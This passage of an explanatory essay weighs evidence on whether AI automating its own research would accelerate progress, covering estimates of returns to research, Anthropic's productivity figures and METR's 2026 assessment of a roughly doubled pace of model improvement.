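The *AI futures timelines and takeoff model* leaves out the automation of chip design and production. Lifland, one of its makers, expects automation to speed up both more slowly than it speeds up software, but thinks the effect might be substantial within a year. He therefore puts the chance of superintelligence within three years of fully automated coding higher than the model's estimate, even if better judgement alone can't sustain the acceleration. A takeoff that stalled for lack of experiments could resume when the new chips arrived.

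## How quickly improvements get harder to find

Headroom, theory, knowledge and experiments all affect how much progress a unit of research brings. Researchers can estimate this amount from past records without knowing how much each factor contributes. This amount usually falls over time because people find the easier improvements first, and the speed of takeoff depends heavily on how fast it falls.

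### Research productivity outside AI

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured the fall in research productivity, which they defined as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end that pace required 18 times as many researchers. They found similar declines in farming, medicine and individual companies. Across the US economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, yet the economy's productivity was growing more slowly.

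Thorstad used these results in *Against the singularity hypothesis* to argue against an intelligence explosion, which would require AI to improve at an accelerating rate through many generations. In most fields, sustaining even a constant rate of improvement takes more and more research, and he saw no good reason to expect AI design to be an exception. He added that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in areas such as chess. The chess example is weaker because those gains are measured in Elo, which is a logarithmic scale.

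The usual reply is that Bloom's researchers were people, and better chips did not create more of them. In a closed loop, where every doubling of software efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers, progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as many researchers as the one before, and slows down if it needs more. If researchers never duplicate one another's work, then at a steady pace

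researchers needed for a doubling = 2^β × researchers needed for the previous doubling

where β, as in Jones's equation, measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Chips went through about 21 doublings while research effort grew 18-fold, so each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the last. This makes β about 0.2 and the returns to research, r, about 5. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of about 3, so each doubling of productivity needed eight or nine times as many researchers as the last, and r was only about 0.3.

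Research productivity fell in both the chip industry and the whole economy, but a closed loop with the chip industry's r would accelerate, while one with the economy's r would soon slow down. Thorstad's evidence is therefore a strong reason to expect β above zero for AI, but it does not settle whether r is below 1. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes a related point about human history, in which writing, printing and digital networks let more people build on the same results. Progress can accelerate when such changes outweigh the growing effort each improvement takes.

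### Estimating r for software

Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the growth rate of software, δ L^λ A^(−β). This rate stays constant only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β, which means that λ times the growth rate of research effort must equal β times the growth rate of software. Since r is λ/β, it follows that

r = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort

The formula holds only when progress is steady, so it suits the years before AI began to contribute much. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects estimates of how long software efficiency took to double.

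| Area | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Training image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Training translation systems | 4 to 6 months |
| Training systems to play Go | 4 months |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14) |
| Algorithms of all kinds, on very large problems | Under a year for about a quarter; 1 to 3 years for another quarter; almost no gain for the rest |

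Forethought gave most weight to language models. The cost of running them at a given level of performance had halved about every 3.6 months, partly because hardware got cheaper and profit margins fell. As a compromise, Forethought estimated that software efficiency doubled about every six months.

The growth of research effort is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. If software efficiency doubles twice a year and the number of researchers doubles once, r is 2. If the number of researchers triples instead, that is about 1.6 doublings, and r falls to about 1.3. It is also unclear whose effort to count, because each company uses ideas from the whole field, and total headcount includes many people who do no research.

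### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden started from Epoch AI's data on computer vision, which they considered the best available. In that data, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They then made five adjustments to estimate r for the case where AI does all AI research and the supply of chips stays constant.

| Step | r after the step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
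| Computer vision | 1.4 | Measured |
| Better models are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 | Judgement between two kinds of study |
| Gains from techniques applied after training | 4 | Judgement |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 | Judgement |
| No new, larger scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 | Ratio of two measurements |
| Returns get worse as software improves | 1.2 | Calculated from a guess about headroom |

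The first adjustment accounts for gains in capability. If a new method halves the cost of training, a company can use the saving to train a better model instead of running more copies of the old one. Davidson and Houlden asked how many doublings of the number of copies would be as useful as the better model. They estimated about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity, and chose 2.

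The computer vision figure also leaves out techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompts and software that gives a model tools. Davidson and Houlden multiplied r by 1.45 to account for them, but gave no calculation for that number. They noted that gains from these techniques might soon run out unless the underlying model also improved.

The other three adjustments lower the estimate. One accounts for computing power for experiments, which grew every year for past researchers but would not grow in this scenario. Davidson and Houlden reduced r by only a quarter for this, because training runs had grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of frontier-sized experiments had not been rising.

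Researchers could also look for methods that work only on larger hardware, and each increase in scale may have brought new improvements that were easy to find. OpenAI excluded such gains by measuring efficiency at a constant level of ability, and found that it doubled every 16 months for image recognition. Epoch AI's method gave a doubling time of 9 months, so Davidson and Houlden multiplied r by 9/16.

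This correction could be much too small. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by the smaller of that compute and the quality of its algorithms. With a training compute of 10, raising algorithm quality from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing unless training compute also grows. Past progress would then be a poor guide to what software could achieve on fixed hardware.

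The last adjustment applies their assumption that r falls steadily to zero at the effective limit, here ten orders of magnitude away. Starting from 1.7, r would fall by 0.17 per order of magnitude. They expected about three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030, which would lower r by about 0.5.

Together, the two upward adjustments multiply r by 2.9 and the three downward ones multiply it by about 0.3, so the final figure depends on two large corrections that nearly cancel. If better models are worth 1.7 doublings instead of 2, r is about 1.0, and if they are worth 2.5, it is about 1.5. Without the 1.45 multiplier, r would be about 0.8 and the loop would slow down from the start. Even the two measured inputs come from image recognition, while AI research now depends on language models.

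Davidson and Houlden allowed for this by using a range that extends by a factor of three in each direction, from 0.4 to 3.6, and spreading the probability evenly on a log scale. About 58% of that range lies above 1, which is why they estimate about a 60% chance that progress will accelerate after the initial jump. The 60% figure therefore reflects how they chose the range and isn't separate evidence that r exceeds 1. They also acknowledge that weaker AI systems will have found many of the easy improvements before full automation, so r may be lower by then.

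### A threshold for current models

Later estimates are also close to 1. Tadepalli estimated returns for efficiency of 1.07, and Cunningham and colleagues used exactly 1, because both software efficiency and research effort had roughly tripled each year. Their figure measures the return to all research inputs together, including computing power, whereas Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 measures the return to thinking alone and includes a deduction for fixed computing power, so the two aren't directly comparable.

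Cunningham and colleagues then asked whether the loop was already strong enough to sustain an acceleration with people still in it. They measured capability with Epoch AI's combined benchmark scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. An acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × growth in research effort per index point × index points per unit of software growth > 1

The last term is about 6.5, the number of points a model gains when effective compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). With a return to research of 1, each point has to add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

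To estimate the actual figure, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which scores 16 points less. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported working about four times as fast with Claude, which gives

ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09

or 9% per point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes people's work, and people are only one input to research. If labour and computing power have equal weight, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, and the figure drops to about 4% per point.

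Other assumptions have the opposite effect. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and AI's usefulness has probably risen faster later in that period. If all of the fourfold gain came in the last eight points, it averaged 17% per point over those eight. The highest estimate of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite is tenfold a year. With research effort still tripling, that rate would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%.

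The calculation is therefore too sensitive to show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. In a July note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill, who helped write the paper, called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They found no overwhelming evidence for any bottleneck and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic has published more about its own self-improvement loop than most AI companies have about theirs. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. A securities filing in October reported that third-quarter output per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

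These numbers greatly overstate the gain in research. Anthropic warned that even the eightfold figure almost certainly exaggerated the rise in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Some of the extra code also went into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Human review of code then became a bottleneck. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

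Surveys give figures in between. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude as without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

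Claude's average speed-up on Anthropic's training-code test rose from about 3 times to about 52 times, which is good evidence that newer models are better at research with a clear score. The test can't show how quickly improvements get harder to find, because every model starts from the same unimproved code. A real research project starts from code that earlier researchers have improved, so each new gain is likely to take more work.

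In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work Claude led. If Claude had done that 26% instantly and people had done the rest at their old speed, research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any larger gain must have come from people working faster with Claude's help, which the 26% does not measure.

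### METR's assessment

METR made the most thorough outside study of the loop. Its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

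Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up was closer to 1.3 or to 3.

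METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

The 80% figure is much harder to check than the doubling because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Even the redacted evidence may not have been decisive. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic supplied the data while preparing to sell its shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

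Part of the speed-up probably had other causes. METR thought that factors besides AI had influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found that three had accelerated, around the time companies introduced reasoning models. Reinforcement learning opened up a new supply of improvements, which might have sped up progress for a while even if people had done all the research. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggested that this was because recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

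If METR is right about AI's share, AI must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra's reasoning has three steps.

1. Capability grows through both software and computing power. If each supplied half of the earlier progress, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Software progress depends on both researchers and experiments. If these have equal weight and computing power doesn't grow any faster, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software progress, which is four to nine times.
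3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, it might need to be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models. The agreement with the tenfold figure is encouraging, but it is weak support because the staff reports share the surveys' problems and Cotra regards the figure as very uncertain.

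Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met if progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and automation is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July.

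### Why a faster year does not show that r exceeds 1

A single improvement in researchers' tools can temporarily double the pace of progress even when r is well below 1. Suppose that software doubles four times a year, that β is 0.25, and that staff and computing power grow just fast enough to keep this pace steady. A new AI tool then raises researchers' productivity by a fixed amount, which doubles the pace. Further improvements now get harder to find more quickly, but staff and computing power grow no faster than before, so progress slows. The pace is 1.33 times its original level after one year, 1.14 times after two, and 1.07 times after three.

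AI would have to provide a second boost as large as the first to keep progress at double speed for the whole first year. If Anthropic's pace stayed at about double for a year, as METR's figures suggest, AI's contribution probably grew a great deal in that time. But Anthropic also had more computing power to train and run its models, while r describes what would happen if AI had to produce its own further gains without more chips.

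Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, report that several people, including the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, have said that agents contribute to frontier research but pick only the low-hanging fruit. The paper compares an agent to a robot that helps harvest apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it speeds up the harvest until those branches are bare. Likewise, the speed-up in research would last only if new models could find harder improvements before the easy ones ran out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's assessment as finding no strong diminishing returns so far, which counts against the idea that the easy gains had already run out by October.

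The technologist Ramez Naam raised a more general doubt in 2014. He supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. If a designer with an intelligence of 1 can build a mind with an intelligence of 1, then a designer with an intelligence of 2 can build a mind with an intelligence of only √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70% of the designer's.

This example assumes that every designer starts from scratch, whereas an AI can start from its own code and add to it. Under the same rule for difficulty, a mind with intelligence 2 that does two units of work on its own design reaches √(4 + 2), or 2.45. Its next versions reach 2.91 and 3.37. Intelligence keeps rising, but by about the same amount each time, so there is still no explosion. Naam's conclusion therefore still holds if difficulty rises that steeply. Nobody has shown that it does, and the estimates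 of r near 1 suggest that rising difficulty and rising ability are much more evenly matched.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thought METR's assessment strongly supported the claim that AI will soon automate its own research, but only moderately supported the claim that progress will then keep accelerating.

The first link is that a more capable model provides more research labour. Davidson came to think this link was much stronger than he had previously believed, because moderate gains in capability had brought large gains in labour.

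In the second case, more labour leads to more research overall. Labour had apparently doubled the pace of research without causing a shortage of experiments, which rules out the strictest views of the compute bottleneck. Compute could still become a bottleneck somewhat later, and there could still be a shortage of the larger training runs that some new algorithms need.

In the third link, more research leads to more capable models. Davidson credited some of the recent progress to reinforcement learning, which had made improvements easier to find. He pointed out that people who doubt that AI labour caused the speed-up should conclude that research was more productive than they had thought. That productivity may not last, since the gains from a new technique can run out.

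In *When AI Builds AI* (2026), its report on a workshop about automated AI research, CSET had already warned that new data might fit both the view that progress will accelerate and the view that it will level off. Under Davidson and Houlden's rule for doubling times, once AI does all the research, an r of 1.2 makes the second doubling of software about 3% quicker than the first, while an r of 0.8 makes it about 5% slower. METR's interval for the speed-up, from 1.5 to 2.8, is far too wide to reveal a difference that small. After ten doublings, if r stayed constant, progress would be 1.4 times as fast as at the start with an r of 1.2 and 0.6 times as fast with an r of 0.8.
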